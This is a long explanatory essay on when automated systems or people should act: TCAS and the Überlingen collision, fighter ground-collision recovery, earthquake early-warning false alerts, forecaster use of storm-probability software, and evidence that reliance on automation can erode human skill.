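A copilot in the Tupolev, who had no official duties on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb. The instructor in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then made things worse by saying that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, when it was on their left.

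Either instruction could have worked if both crews had followed the same plan. The aircraft had been flying at about 36,000 feet and collided at 34,890. The Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level, and the gap would have been larger if the Tupolev had climbed. Instead, one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, and both descended.

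The Tupolev's crew had some reason to trust the controller. Their operations manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found that the international rules were incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller had no automatic way of knowing what TCAS had commanded. He depended on a radio report from the Boeing, which came 23 seconds after the command and overlapped with another transmission.

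Guidance on this conflict already existed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, had circulated training objectives in 1997 that told pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's instruction conflicted with it. Two airliners had nearly collided over Japan in January 2001 after a pilot manoeuvred against a TCAS command. Eight weeks after Überlingen, ICAO's *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002) urged governments to make sure that airlines taught and tested the correct response. (ACAS is the international name for systems of this kind.)

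Today's rules contain the firm requirement that the BFU asked for. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow the command immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports a command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from any others that the manoeuvre affects.

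The rule must apply to everyone because the two systems coordinate. ICAO's training material says that a pilot who ignores a command makes the other aircraft's TCAS less effective than it would be if the pilot's own aircraft had no TCAS. The other system's chosen manoeuvre depends on both crews complying, so a pilot who stops to reconsider also reduces the other crew's protection.

The problem continued after the rule was written down. In FlightGlobal, Learmount describes a later near miss in which the pilot of a Boeing 767 followed a controller's instruction to climb despite a TCAS command to descend. The other aircraft was climbing as TCAS had commanded, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace and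 found that pilots often do not fly the commands correctly. The FAA reported in its earlier booklet that manoeuvres in the wrong direction had become rare. These findings can both be true because a pilot can move in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly.

A command that relies on a person needs a plan for what happens when that person does something else. A newer version of the software, whose standards date from 2008, can reverse a command in more situations where two aircraft are moving the same way because one pilot has disobeyed.

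### Taking over at the last moment

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a steep turn can't respond to a prompt or command, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with stored terrain data, waits until barely enough time remains to avoid the ground, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. The pilot can override it.

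The US Air Force developed the system with Lockheed Martin and NASA to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes account for 26 percent of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

Waiting so long has two advantages. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive on purpose, and an earlier intervention would get in their way. Waiting also makes a false alarm less likely. A diving pilot with ten seconds left may be about to pull up, but a pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would nearly always have pulled up before the last moment. The chance that the pilot needs help, *p*, therefore rises as time runs out. PRAIM's designers used the same logic when they held back the alert until the radiologist had finished reading.

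The delay is acceptable only because the machine needs so little time to act. Fighter Sweep describes one case in which the system began recovering a student pilot's aircraft at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed, a vertical dive covers 8,760 feet in about eight seconds, and most pilots who black out are incapacitated for far longer than that. Less than 30 seconds passed between the loss of control and the full recovery.

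The Air Force began installing the system in F-16s in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Two other pilots died in this kind of crash in November and December 2014, while the system was still being installed. The developers have since reported higher totals. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots saved in 12 incidents. The two pages were probably written at different times.

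These counts come from organisations that built the system, but they are more convincing than most counts of saves, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground would almost certainly have crashed without the recovery. The laboratory's claim that the system can prevent 98 percent of such crashes is harder to assess, because the counts leave out crashes the system failed to prevent. They also leave out unnecessary recoveries, which would help to show how much harm a wrong action does.

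Software can't hold a tornado warning until a forecaster can no longer help, because by then it would usually be too late for the public as well. An aircraft needs only a moment to respond, but people need minutes to hear a warning and reach shelter.

### Warning first and checking afterwards

An earthquake leaves no time for anyone to review a warning. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, detects an earthquake after it has begun. Seismometers near the source pick up the first, faster waves, and software estimates the location and size. Electronic messages can then reach more distant places before the slower waves that do most of the damage.

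Those slower waves travel at very roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they reach a town 35 kilometres away in about ten seconds. If a seismologist took 30 seconds to check each detection, the waves would be about 105 kilometres from the source by the time the check was done, and most of the people who needed a warning would not get one. The system therefore sends its alerts automatically, and people examine them later.

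At 8:06 a.m. on 4 December 2025, phones received an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, said this was the first time the system had delivered a wholly false alert because of something that happened in the field, according to KQED. In earlier errors, the system had alerted more people than necessary.

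USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) gives the preliminary explanation that the software misidentified data from five seismometers near the California-Nevada border as a single earthquake. Three produced false readings because of a communications fault between Reno and the processing centres. A fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such false signals were not sufficient.

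Five stations seem like strong confirmation, but three of them shared a fault. Suppose each station had a one-in-1,000 chance of a false reading at a given moment. If the faults were independent, all five would be wrong together once in 10^15 such moments. If a single fault with the same probability could affect three of them, the figure would be once in 10^9, a million times as often. (These probabilities are invented.)

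The USGS cancelled the alert and announced on X that there had been no earthquake (2 News Nevada, 2025). It also deleted the event from its website. People can learn from a cancellation that they are safe, but it can't undo a fall on the way to shelter or restore the trust of someone who ignores the next alert. An automatic alert makes sense here mainly because these harms are usually small compared with those of failing to warn before a damaging earthquake.

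Checking afterwards also means finding out why the alert went wrong. An article on Rep. Kevin Mullin's website reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said the error drew attention to federal funding cuts and layoffs, while the Interior Department called the cause "purely technical". The USGS listed technical faults but, in its short account, did not say whether more staff would have found them sooner. The agency is changing how the software handles false signals while still requiring very fast alerts. It has not added a human check, which would make the alerts too slow to be useful.

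### Stopping until someone has looked

Sometimes the system can make time for a reanalysis by stopping the process. A broker's software can hold an order for a million shares in case the customer meant a thousand. A hospital laboratory can hold an implausible potassium result while a technician repeats the test. Software can pause an AI agent before it takes a risky action, such as deleting files. If the agent can safely stay paused, the reviewer can take as long as necessary.

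A hold is possible only if the operator controls the process and waiting does less harm than a mistake. It works best if the case doesn't change in the meantime. A blood sample changes slowly enough to test again. A share price can move within seconds, so a trader may lose money even if the reviewer eventually approves the order.

Let *D* be the harm done by the delay. The earlier rule for raising an alert then becomes:

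*p* > (*C* + *D*) / (*rL*)

As before, *C* is the cost of the review and *r* is the chance that it succeeds. With the earlier values (*L* is 50 times *C*, and *r* is 0.8), a delay that does harm equal to four times *C* raises the threshold from 2.5 to 12.5 percent.

Holds also create queues. If a laboratory holds results faster than its technician can check them, doctors start asking for the delayed results. The technician may then approve results unchecked, which defeats the purpose of the hold.

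The laboratory could instead release each result automatically after an hour, but that brings back the original problem. A hold with a time limit needs a second default for results still unreviewed when the limit expires. A hold with no time limit is safer when a result is probably wrong, but dangerous when the result is correct and a patient urgently needs it.

Forecasters can delay some of their decisions while they examine a storm. For example, they have sometimes let a tornado warning expire just before a damaging tornado struck. If an algorithm still gave the storm a high probability, the software could extend the warning for a few minutes until someone had taken another look. This would prolong the interruption for people in the warned area, and an office would need to limit the extensions so that an unattended warning didn't continue all evening. Extensions would protect only people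 who already had a warning, not those in the path of a storm that the forecaster had missed.

### Matching the default to the case

The first column of the table below compares the time available with the time people need on a busy day.

Safety-net alerts for tornadoes are among the hardest cases because there may be only minutes to act, sometimes nobody is free to review the alert, and cancelling a false public warning only partly undoes its harm. When the chance that an alert is right (*p*) is low, the best default is usually to pass the alert to another forecaster and issue no warning if nobody can review it. Better automated storm forecasts could raise *p* enough to change that choice. Until then, the office is accepting some missed tornadoes and should record them as a consequence of its default.

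| Time available for review | Cost of a wrong automatic action | Can anyone undo it? | What should happen if nobody answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As long as needed, because the process can wait | High | No | Hold the action until someone has looked | An unusually large trade |
| Usually enough | Low | Yes | The machine acts, and a person can reverse it | Starting a standby pump |
| Sometimes enough | High if most alerts are false | Partly | Pass the alert to another person, then take no action | A tornado alert for a storm with no warning |
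| Enough to look, but not to debate | Usually low if everyone follows the same rule | Usually, once the conflict is over | The machine prompts, then commands | TCAS |
| None, because the person may be unconscious | Low if the machine waits until the last moment | Usually, because the pilot can override it | The machine acts | Auto GCAS |
| None, because a review would use up the warning time | Usually low for each person | Partly | The machine warns, and people check afterwards | ShakeAlert |
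| None | Very high | No | Take no automatic action, and redesign the process so that people can decide earlier | Firing at an unidentified aircraft |

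## Dividing the work between forecaster and machine

With a safety net, the forecaster takes the first look, and an alert has no effect if nobody has time for a second. Researchers at NSSL and its partners have spent more than a decade working on a different arrangement, in which software drafts a forecast for every storm and keeps it up to date. The forecaster changes the draft where a person can improve it, and a storm that nobody has time to review still has a draft forecast.

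With a first guess of this kind, the software does the routine work and the forecaster catches its mistakes, which reverses their roles in a safety net. Karstens and colleagues let forecasters largely decide for themselves which parts of the work to keep, and recorded what the forecasters did.

### Four levels of automation

Their tests were part of a project to replace on-or-off warnings with probabilistic hazard information, or PHI. For each storm, PHI gives an area, a direction and speed, and a chance of severe weather that changes over the forecast period. Forecasters can then derive warnings and other products from it.

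The researchers ran three weeks of tests each spring from 2014 to 2017. The 30 places went to 27 National Weather Service forecasters, three of whom returned in 2017. On each of the first four days of a week, they worked through a live event and an archived one replayed as if live. Emergency managers joined in 2015 and broadcasters in 2016, and both used the forecasts to make simulated decisions, such as whether to sound the sirens. Everyone thought aloud while researchers took notes, and the software logged what the forecasters did.

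ProbSevere provided the first guesses for severe thunderstorms, outlining each storm and updating the outline about every two minutes. After the 2015 tests, the researchers settled on four levels of automation. In the table, "everything else" means the storm's speed and direction, their uncertainty, the trend in probability and a written discussion.

| Level | Who controls the storm's area | Who controls everything else |
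|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual | The forecaster | The forecaster |
| 2. Forecaster's area | The forecaster | The software, except where the forecaster overrides it |
| 3. Machine's area | The software, which redraws it as the storm moves | The software, except where the forecaster overrides it |
| 4. Fully automatic | The software | The software |

Forecasters also needed to move between levels during a storm, and Karstens and colleagues list six such handovers. In three of them, the forecaster takes over the whole forecast, takes over the area while another part of the forecast stays automatic, or takes over another part while the area stays automatic. The other three return the same work to the software.

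Suppose the software is handling a weak storm alone at 5:00. At 5:20 hail looks likely, so the forecaster rewrites the discussion and raises the probability but lets the software keep moving the area. At 5:40 the storm turns right and the outline falls behind, so the forecaster takes over the area too. By 6:30 the storm is dying and the forecaster hands everything back to the software. This last step is the easiest to forget, and forgetting it leaves the forecaster updating the forecast for a storm that no longer needs attention.

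The software could not issue a warning by itself. From 2016 it issued an advisory, a lower-grade statement, for each storm it handled, and only a forecaster could upgrade that to a warning. If no forecaster was attending to a storm, it therefore still got an advisory.

### How much the software's design mattered

Forecasters made about 60 percent of their forecasts manually in 2015. A year later, they left the area to the machine in more than 80 percent. The tool for using ProbSevere's guidance had changed a great deal in between. The shift doesn't show that forecasters had learned to trust the machine, because most of them were new and the guidance itself was much the same.

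| Year | Forecasters | How the tool handled storm areas | What forecasters used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6 | Adjusting an area took it away from the software | About 60% manual, the rest split between levels 2 and 3 |
| 2016 | 9 | A tick box set who controlled the area, but the tool discarded edits to areas the software controlled | Over 80% level 3 |
| 2017 | 9 | Forecasters could edit only the areas they controlled, and could move more easily between levels | Mostly level 3, with slightly more of levels 1 and 2 |

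The 2016 figure probably overstates how willing forecasters were to accept the machine's areas. Some forecasters reshaped an area, but the tool dropped their changes after they issued the forecast. Once the researchers fixed this, forecasters changed the area in about 20 percent of first guesses, up from about 10 percent.

The percentages also cover only forecasts that the software could have drafted. In 2016 and 2017, forecasters had to draw every tornado area themselves, so the 80 percent figure excludes tornadoes.

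One good reason to credit the redesign with much of the change is that forecasters in the same year differed less from one another than each year's group differed from the next, as we would expect if the tool were influencing them all in the same way. But the storms also changed from year to year, and no comparison group used the old tool. Each test produced hundreds of forecasts from only six or nine people, so one person's habits could affect dozens of them. Karstens and colleagues recruited people with varied experience from different regions, but they accept that the findings may not hold for all forecasters.

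The log also measures use rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether the forecasts at level 3 were better than the manual ones, or whether forecasters improved the numbers they changed. In the 2014 tests, automated guidance alone showed potential for more reliable probabilities and smaller false-alarm areas than the forecasters produced, but it did worse on other verification measures.

An office that introduces first guesses should therefore be cautious about treating how often forecasters use them as a measure of trust, because a badly designed control may be the reason.

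### What forecasters kept for themselves

When forecasters shared a forecast with the software, they overrode the discussion and the probability trend more than 80 percent of the time. They changed the speed and direction in 40 to 50 percent of cases, and the area in only 10 to 20 percent.

Forecasters had a good reason to reject the early trends. Until 2017, the first guess showed the current probability declining in a straight line, so a storm that was about to strengthen looked as though it would fade. That year the researchers added a model that predicted the trend, and forecasters' use of the machine's probabilities rose from about 5 to 30 percent. They still replaced the machine's figure in about 70 percent of cases.

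Some of the increase could be automation bias, and checking would require comparing the accepted and rejected probabilities with what the storms did.

The case for letting forecasters write the discussion is easier to make. In a 2017 simulation, six emergency managers rated each part of the forecast for its importance to their decisions, and all six gave the discussion 10 out of 10. The storm's arrival time came second, and the probabilities came fifth and sixth. The sample was small, and the managers had been talking to the forecasters all week, but the result makes sense because a manager deciding whether to clear a stadium needs to know what the forecaster expects and why.

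The arrival time comes from the storm's position and motion, so it soon becomes wrong if nobody updates them. The software does this updating well. The managers' two highest-rated items therefore support having the forecaster explain the storm while the software keeps its position current.

### Minor storms for the machine, severe ones by hand

Karstens and colleagues found that forecasters used less automation as the hazard became more severe. The forecasters preferred to leave storms below the severe threshold to the software and to handle the most dangerous ones entirely by hand.

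This pattern arose partly because the tornado guidance was weak. In 2015, the software generated a tornado area wherever it found strong enough rotation, and it generated so many that forecasters deleted them and started again. They recommended drawing tornado areas manually, and the researchers followed that advice for the next two years. We can't tell from this what forecasters would have done with a better first guess.

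Still, there are sensible reasons for forecasters to handle the worst storms themselves. A mistake that would usually do little harm in a weak storm can kill people in a violent tornado. Forecasters couldn't see how the guidance produced its probabilities, so it was hard to know when to trust the numbers. People who have to act on a forecast of dangerous weather also want a forecaster to explain it.

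The work is usually manageable too. One forecaster can maintain four or five areas by hand. In an analysis cited by Karstens and colleagues, the number of tornado warnings in force at once in an office's area peaked at four or fewer in about 93 percent of cases and at five or fewer in about 97 percent.

The problem is the other 3 percent, which include the large outbreaks. A rule that gives severe storms to the forecaster creates the most manual work when the forecaster has the least time for it.

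Suppose a forecaster is following ten storms, and each storm's forecast takes one minute to update by hand every ten minutes. Updating all ten by hand leaves no time for analysis. If seven storms are minor and the software updates their forecasts, the forecaster has seven minutes left to analyse the other three, or more than two minutes each. In an outbreak, eight of the ten may be severe. If the software then updates only the two minor storms, the forecaster has two minutes left to analyse the other eight, or 15 seconds each.

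Dividing the tasks within each storm would be better. If the software also moved the areas of the severe storms, and this halved the work on each, the eight storms would take four minutes and leave six for analysis, or 45 seconds per storm. The forecaster would still decide whether to warn and what to say. This is level 3, and the forecasters who used it in the tests seemed to get the most done.

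Some of the minor storms left to the software will become dangerous, and a forecaster who has stopped watching them may not notice. The software then filters what the forecaster sees. An office that works this way needs a safety-net alert more than one whose forecasters analyse every storm, but the alert would have to do more, because nobody would have made a first analysis for it to back up.

### Where the saved time went

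Forecasters at level 3 no longer had to keep moving an area to match the storm. Karstens and colleagues saw some of them use the time this saved to examine radar data and guidance, which is the subjective analysis that a safety net relies on. Others used it to produce more forecasts or more information about each one.

The software's log shows the same variety. The researchers multiplied the number of forecasts each person made by the time each forecast took, and found that some forecasters spent far more of the session producing forecasts than others, leaving less time for analysis. The log doesn't show how anyone used the remaining time, though the researchers also watched the forecasters and heard some of them describe their strategies.

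Forecasters often had good reasons to write more. Emergency managers were waiting for the discussion, and a few forecasters found they could serve the managers faster by issuing the storm's area first and adding the text right after. The notes also helped forecasters when they returned to a storm during a busy period.

In 2016, forecasts took about a minute longer to produce than in the other years, even though the software was drawing most of the areas. Karstens and colleagues blame confusing controls and two extra tasks. Forecasters had to choose a probability at which the warning area would end and label their confidence in words that had to agree with the probability trend. Forecasting became faster again after the researchers dropped the first task and merged the second into the trend.

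An office that adopts first guesses to make room for reanalysis will have to protect that time. Otherwise forecasters could easily spend it answering requests for updates, because nobody is waiting for a second look at a storm that seems harmless.

### Warnings that move with the storm

Letting the software manage the warning area also makes a different kind of warning possible. A conventional US warning covers a fixed area. Karstens and colleagues note that forecasters can't add to it, so they have to issue a series of warnings as a storm moves.

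Issuing a new warning only when a storm nears the edge of the last one gives neighbouring towns very different amounts of notice. Suppose a storm travels one kilometre a minute, each warning covers the next 30 kilometres, and the forecaster issues the second warning when the storm has gone 25. A town 29 kilometres from the starting point gets 29 minutes' notice, but a town two kilometres further on gets only 6. If the warning instead moved forward every two minutes and always reached 30 kilometres ahead, both towns would get 29 minutes.

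Moving warnings by hand would take too long. If each update takes 30 seconds, a forecaster tracking five storms would need two and a half minutes of work every two minutes. The software can move them easily, but then the warnings people receive depend on its estimate of where each storm is going.

That estimate is often the weak point. Forecasters in the tests changed the machine's speed and direction nearly half the time. When forecast offices later tried automatic PHI for severe thunderstorms, most of the criticism was about storm motion, and one forecaster saw projected paths pointing in the opposite direction to the average storm. Unlike a fixed warning, which stays where the forecaster put it, a moving warning with that error would drop the warning for people in the storm's path and warn people behind it.

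The forecaster therefore needs to check the storm's motion before letting a warning move, and again if the storm turns, merges or splits. This is much less work than redrawing the warning area every two minutes.

### Better outlooks without less work

A later experiment tested the hope that machine guidance would reduce forecasters' workload. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes tests from May and early June 2022 in which two groups drew outlooks for tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. Each outlook covered one hour that afternoon.

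Both groups could use the Warn-on-Forecast System, which runs 18 slightly different short-range forecasts to show how storms might develop. One group also had an AI system that turned this output into the probability that each storm would produce each hazard. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random, and most spent time in both during their week.

The National Weather Service forecasters made better outlooks with the AI. Their scores, which combine detection and false alarms, were 20 to 25 percent better for wind and hail. The gain for tornadoes was over 50 percent, but there were only 70 tornado reports. Participants also rated the previous day's outlooks and gave the AI group higher marks for all three hazards. Participants from outside the National Weather Service who had the AI did about as well as, or better than, its forecasters without it.

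People with the AI reported looking at more forecast products, often 11 or more, compared with 10 or fewer in the other group. The researchers had expected them to need fewer. People with the AI also weren't significantly more confident.

A case from 3 May suggests why. The AI highlighted northwest Ohio, where the ordinary guidance showed only weak winds. Flora and colleagues think forecasters responded to surprises like this by checking other products to decide whether to trust the AI. The forecasters who had the AI guidance included the area in their outlooks, and wind reports there confirmed their forecasts. In effect, the AI's output served as a safety-net alert, and the extra work was the reanalysis it prompted.

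The additional products may themselves explain part of the improvement. The control group could also have looked at the AI's output, because only an honour system and frequent reminders kept people away from it. The researchers did not set out to measure workload properly. Most participants had a few days at most to learn the new guidance, and with practice, forecasters might learn which products they can skip.

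They also had about an hour to draw each set of outlooks. A forecaster deciding on a tornado warning doesn't have time to open 11 products for every storm, so the benefit might be smaller for warnings, or might depend on showing the right evidence first.

### What US forecasters use now

PHI has since moved from the testbed into some forecast offices. *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information* (Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a fully automatic version, with performance data going back to June 2023. Forecasters see a plume ahead of each storm, which shows where the storm is likely to go and how the danger decreases towards the plume's edges. ProbSevere supplies the probabilities for severe thunderstorms and TORP those for tornadoes. Forecasters use the plumes as guidance but issue the warnings themselves.

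Some forecasters have used the plumes to catch threats they might otherwise miss. Staff at one office were deciding whether to continue a severe thunderstorm warning when a signal from TORP caught their attention. They looked at the circulation again, saw it tightening and issued a tornado warning. Others used the plumes to decide how large a warning area to draw, or to answer emergency managers who asked whether a warning would reach their county.

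Two storms in North Dakota on the evening of 27 June 2025 show why the plumes would be hard to turn into automatic warnings. For the first storm, a tornado plume appeared at 50 percent about 19 minutes before the first reported tornado, while the forecasters' warning came 3 minutes before. For the second, the probability reached 83 percent 7 minutes before the forecasters issued a warning, just as the first tornado report came in. An automatic warning at 80 percent would have gained those 7 minutes on the second storm but missed the first, which peaked at around 70 percent.

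Over the whole event, plumes at the 80 percent level had a probability of detection of 0.85 and a false-alarm ratio of 0.55. At the 90 percent level, the false-alarm ratio fell to 0.33, but the probability of detection also fell, to 0.53. The developers chose this case partly because forecasters had praised the plumes' performance, and isolated supercells suit the algorithms, so the plumes would probably do worse on an ordinary evening.

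The automatic version lowers every tornado probability in a straight line to zero over 30 minutes, whatever the storm is doing. Forecasters used to override a similar default. Calhoun's team proposes replacing the straight-line decline with a predicted trend.

Machine guidance makes forecasters more consistent. In early PHI experiments, forecasters often gave the same storm very different probabilities, and the spread is now much smaller. This consistency helps anyone who deals with more than one forecaster or office. But if forecasters agree because they all started with the same number, a colleague's agreement is weaker evidence that the number is right.

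The system normally processes any storm with at least a 5 percent chance of severe weather. On busy days, when there are too many storms for the server, the developers raise that threshold, in rare cases to more than 30 percent. The system then skips the weaker storms, which are the ones forecasters would most like to leave to it. More computing power would solve this, and an office should have it before relying on the software to watch minor storms.

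The next step may be a tool that drafts warnings. Calhoun and colleagues describe a prototype "recommender" that suggests areas for severe thunderstorm warnings when the probability passes a threshold. The default would be somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, and forecasters could adjust it with a slider. The recommender would begin with lower-priority thunderstorms, leaving forecasters more time for complicated or dangerous ones, and might cover tornadoes later.

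Even the limited version could affect most of the warning workload. In 2025, the National Weather Service (2026) issued 23,434 severe thunderstorm warnings and 3,014 tornado warnings, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Tornado warnings are harder, so the share of time saved would be smaller than the counts suggest.

The recommender would run inside Hazard Services, the agency's new software for issuing warnings. In 2024, the Pittsburgh office became the first to use it for a thunderstorm-related warning, according to NOAA's *Hazardous weather warning system proves its mettle during March tornado outbreaks*. One forecaster there said that, with practice, the software cut the time between deciding on a warning and issuing it from half a minute to 10 seconds. Saving 20 seconds on each of the 116 county warnings that Norman issued on 3 May 1999 would have freed about 39 minutes over ten hours.

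By September 2025, 14 forecast offices were testing the version that might include the recommender, and the agency had scheduled nationwide installation for April to June 2026. In 2026, US forecasters still decide whether to issue each tornado or severe thunderstorm warning, and installing Hazard Services doesn't by itself transfer any decisions to the software.

### Publishing first at The Weather Company

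Forecasters at The Weather Company, a private firm based in Atlanta, used to edit computer guidance before publication, which delayed the company's everyday forecasts by at least two hours. Rose, Eck and colleagues explain in *A Human Over the Loop Forecast Paradigm at The Weather Company (TWC)* how the company removed that delay in July 2014. Under the new arrangement, the guidance goes to customers without waiting for forecasters, who correct it along the way.

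A forecaster draws an area on a map and attaches an instruction, which the software applies whenever a customer requests a forecast for a place in that area. The instruction can limit a value. For example, a forecaster confident that a town will stay above freezing could set a minimum temperature, which would still apply after the next computer run. The limit needs to persist because the software keeps redrafting the first guess, and a correction that disappeared at the next update would be almost useless.

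The company surveyed its US forecasters after about a year. One said preparing the first 60 hours of the forecast for a third of the country used to take up to two hours and now took about 30 minutes. Forecasts had also become more accurate, though Rose and colleagues attribute much of that to better guidance. Another forecaster admitted it was hard to believe how little the old editing had improved the forecast.

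Forecasters complained most that they couldn't see the machine's mistakes in time. New guidance could reach customers 20 to 30 minutes before a forecaster could see on a map what it had changed. In the meantime, forecasters had to click on one place after another to check the published forecast. They were now expected to catch the machine's mistakes, but they had no alert to show them where to look. Several asked for better tools to identify forecasts that had gone wrong.

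This arrangement suits forecasts that can be wrong for half an hour without doing much harm. If the temperature forecast for Thursday is two degrees too high, a forecaster can correct it before most people have made plans, but an error in a tornado warning has to be corrected sooner.

The company's own forecasters worried about relying on the guidance in high-impact weather. One had heard that it predicted winds of only 10 to 20 miles an hour for Myrtle Beach as Tropical Storm Ana came ashore, and feared much larger errors in a hurricane.

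National Weather Service forecasters still choose and edit the guidance behind their everyday forecasts. Stuart, Hartfield and colleagues (2022), in *The Evolving Role of Humans in Weather Prediction and Communication*, expect better guidance to reduce that editing until forecasters do it only for high-impact events. This is the untested judgement of 18 meteorologists and a cognitive-systems engineer, based on webinars and panel discussions. If they are right, forecasters will correct the machine only in the weather where a mistake matters most.

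## Keeping people able to reanalyse

When an alert calls a forecaster back to a storm, the forecaster still needs the skill to read it. People who work with a reliable algorithm may pay less attention because they rely on it to catch whatever they miss, or their skill may decline because they analyse fewer cases themselves.

Loss of attention and loss of skill both lower an office's scores, but they need different remedies. A forecaster who has stopped looking closely can start again tomorrow if given a reason, while one who no longer recognises a collapsing supercell needs practice, which takes time. An announced test can help tell the two apart, because a forecaster who does well on it but misses similar cases at work has probably lost attention.

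### Early warnings from forecasters

In the 1970s the National Weather Service gave its forecasters Model Output Statistics (MOS), which turn the output of a computer model of the atmosphere into local forecasts, such as the chance of rain. Snellman, who ran the scientific services division of the agency's Western Region, warned in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (1977) that a forecaster could now come to work, accept the guidance, put it into words and go home without using any knowledge of meteorology. He used the term "meteorological cancer" for the slow spread of this habit.

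Snellman thought the agency was encouraging forecasters to accept the guidance. Those who departed from it were usually criticised when they were wrong but seldom praised when they were right. Some managers also wanted to leave everything beyond the first few hours of a forecast to the machine. Snellman doubted that people who accepted guidance every day could do well without it in a crisis, and compared them to an athlete who plays important games without ever practising.

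His first evidence was that scores for the national surface forecasts had stopped improving after 1969, and that Chicago's had fallen for six years before recovering. This was weak evidence, as he partly admitted, because complacent forecasters were only one possible reason for the scores.

From December 1975, the Western Region compared each office's rain probabilities with those from MOS, ranked the offices by how much they improved on MOS, and sent them the results every week. That winter, the region's forecasters issued their best rain probabilities yet, and in the later parts of the forecast they beat MOS by more than ever before.

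The forecasters' skill came back within one winter, so Snellman's "cancer" looks more like a loss of attention or motivation than of ability. But the programme had no comparison group, and that winter's weather may have suited the forecasters. They also saw the MOS guidance before writing their own forecasts, so the scores don't measure how well they could have forecast without it.

Uccellini (1992) recounts that budget cuts, and their effect on the staff of trained analysts, hastened a decision to replace hand-drawn weather maps of sea-level pressure with automated ones. Critics, including Bosart (1989), said the national surface analyses had become worse, and an internal review also called this a major problem.

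Uccellini reports that Bosart complained about the quality of the maps. The complaint also matters for skill, because drawing a map by hand makes the analyst consider each observation and decide whether to believe it. Snellman had quoted a similar worry from J. S. Sawyer, a retired British meteorologist. Forecasters had stopped holding daily discussions of the maps, and Sawyer wondered whether newer forecasters would gain the same insight into how the atmosphere works.

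Much of the change in working habits has already happened. Stuart and colleagues describe forecasters who selectively edit machine-made forecasts, and ask whether this is really forecasting. Forecasters also use automated surface analyses, which still contain errors. According to NSSL's *Human Forecasters and Technology*, forecasters once largely ignored computer guidance, but it now dominates the work of many of them.

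Forecasts have improved greatly, thanks largely to better science, observations and computer models. The serious fall in quality that Snellman feared has not happened, but he may still have been right about forecasters' skill, because forecasters can get worse at working alone even as they and the machine do better together.

Tornado forecasters have had little chance to become dependent on detection algorithms, because they trained on base data and distrusted the old algorithms. They could come to depend on a better one, such as TORP.

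### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Medicine has a more direct measurement. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for and removes adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marked suspected growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The study compared unaided examinations from about the three months before AI was introduced with those from about the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

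| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after AI arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or a busier schedule could have lowered the detection rate without any change in skill. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, as we would expect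 if their earlier results had been partly luck.

The last row of the table adds to the doubt. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found unaided a few months earlier. Perhaps they had become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up the difference, but perhaps the new patients simply had fewer adenomas. (The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could also be due to chance.)

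Centres that never received the AI would have been a useful comparison. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, Calafiore (2026) reports on a study of US veterans' hospitals that had such a group. Detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals that received AI devices. It fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at those that didn't, which shows that rates can drift without AI. But the study measured doctors while they had the AI, so it doesn't show how well they would do if they lost it.

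If the Polish decline was real, lost attention seems a more likely cause than lost ability. The doctors averaged 27.6 years of experience and did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so they had hardly been out of practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite one experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which physicians detected less on mammograms when they expected AI support.

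However, the doctors could see that the AI was off, so they had no reason to expect it to catch anything. If their attention had dropped, it must have stayed low out of habit. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to test this.

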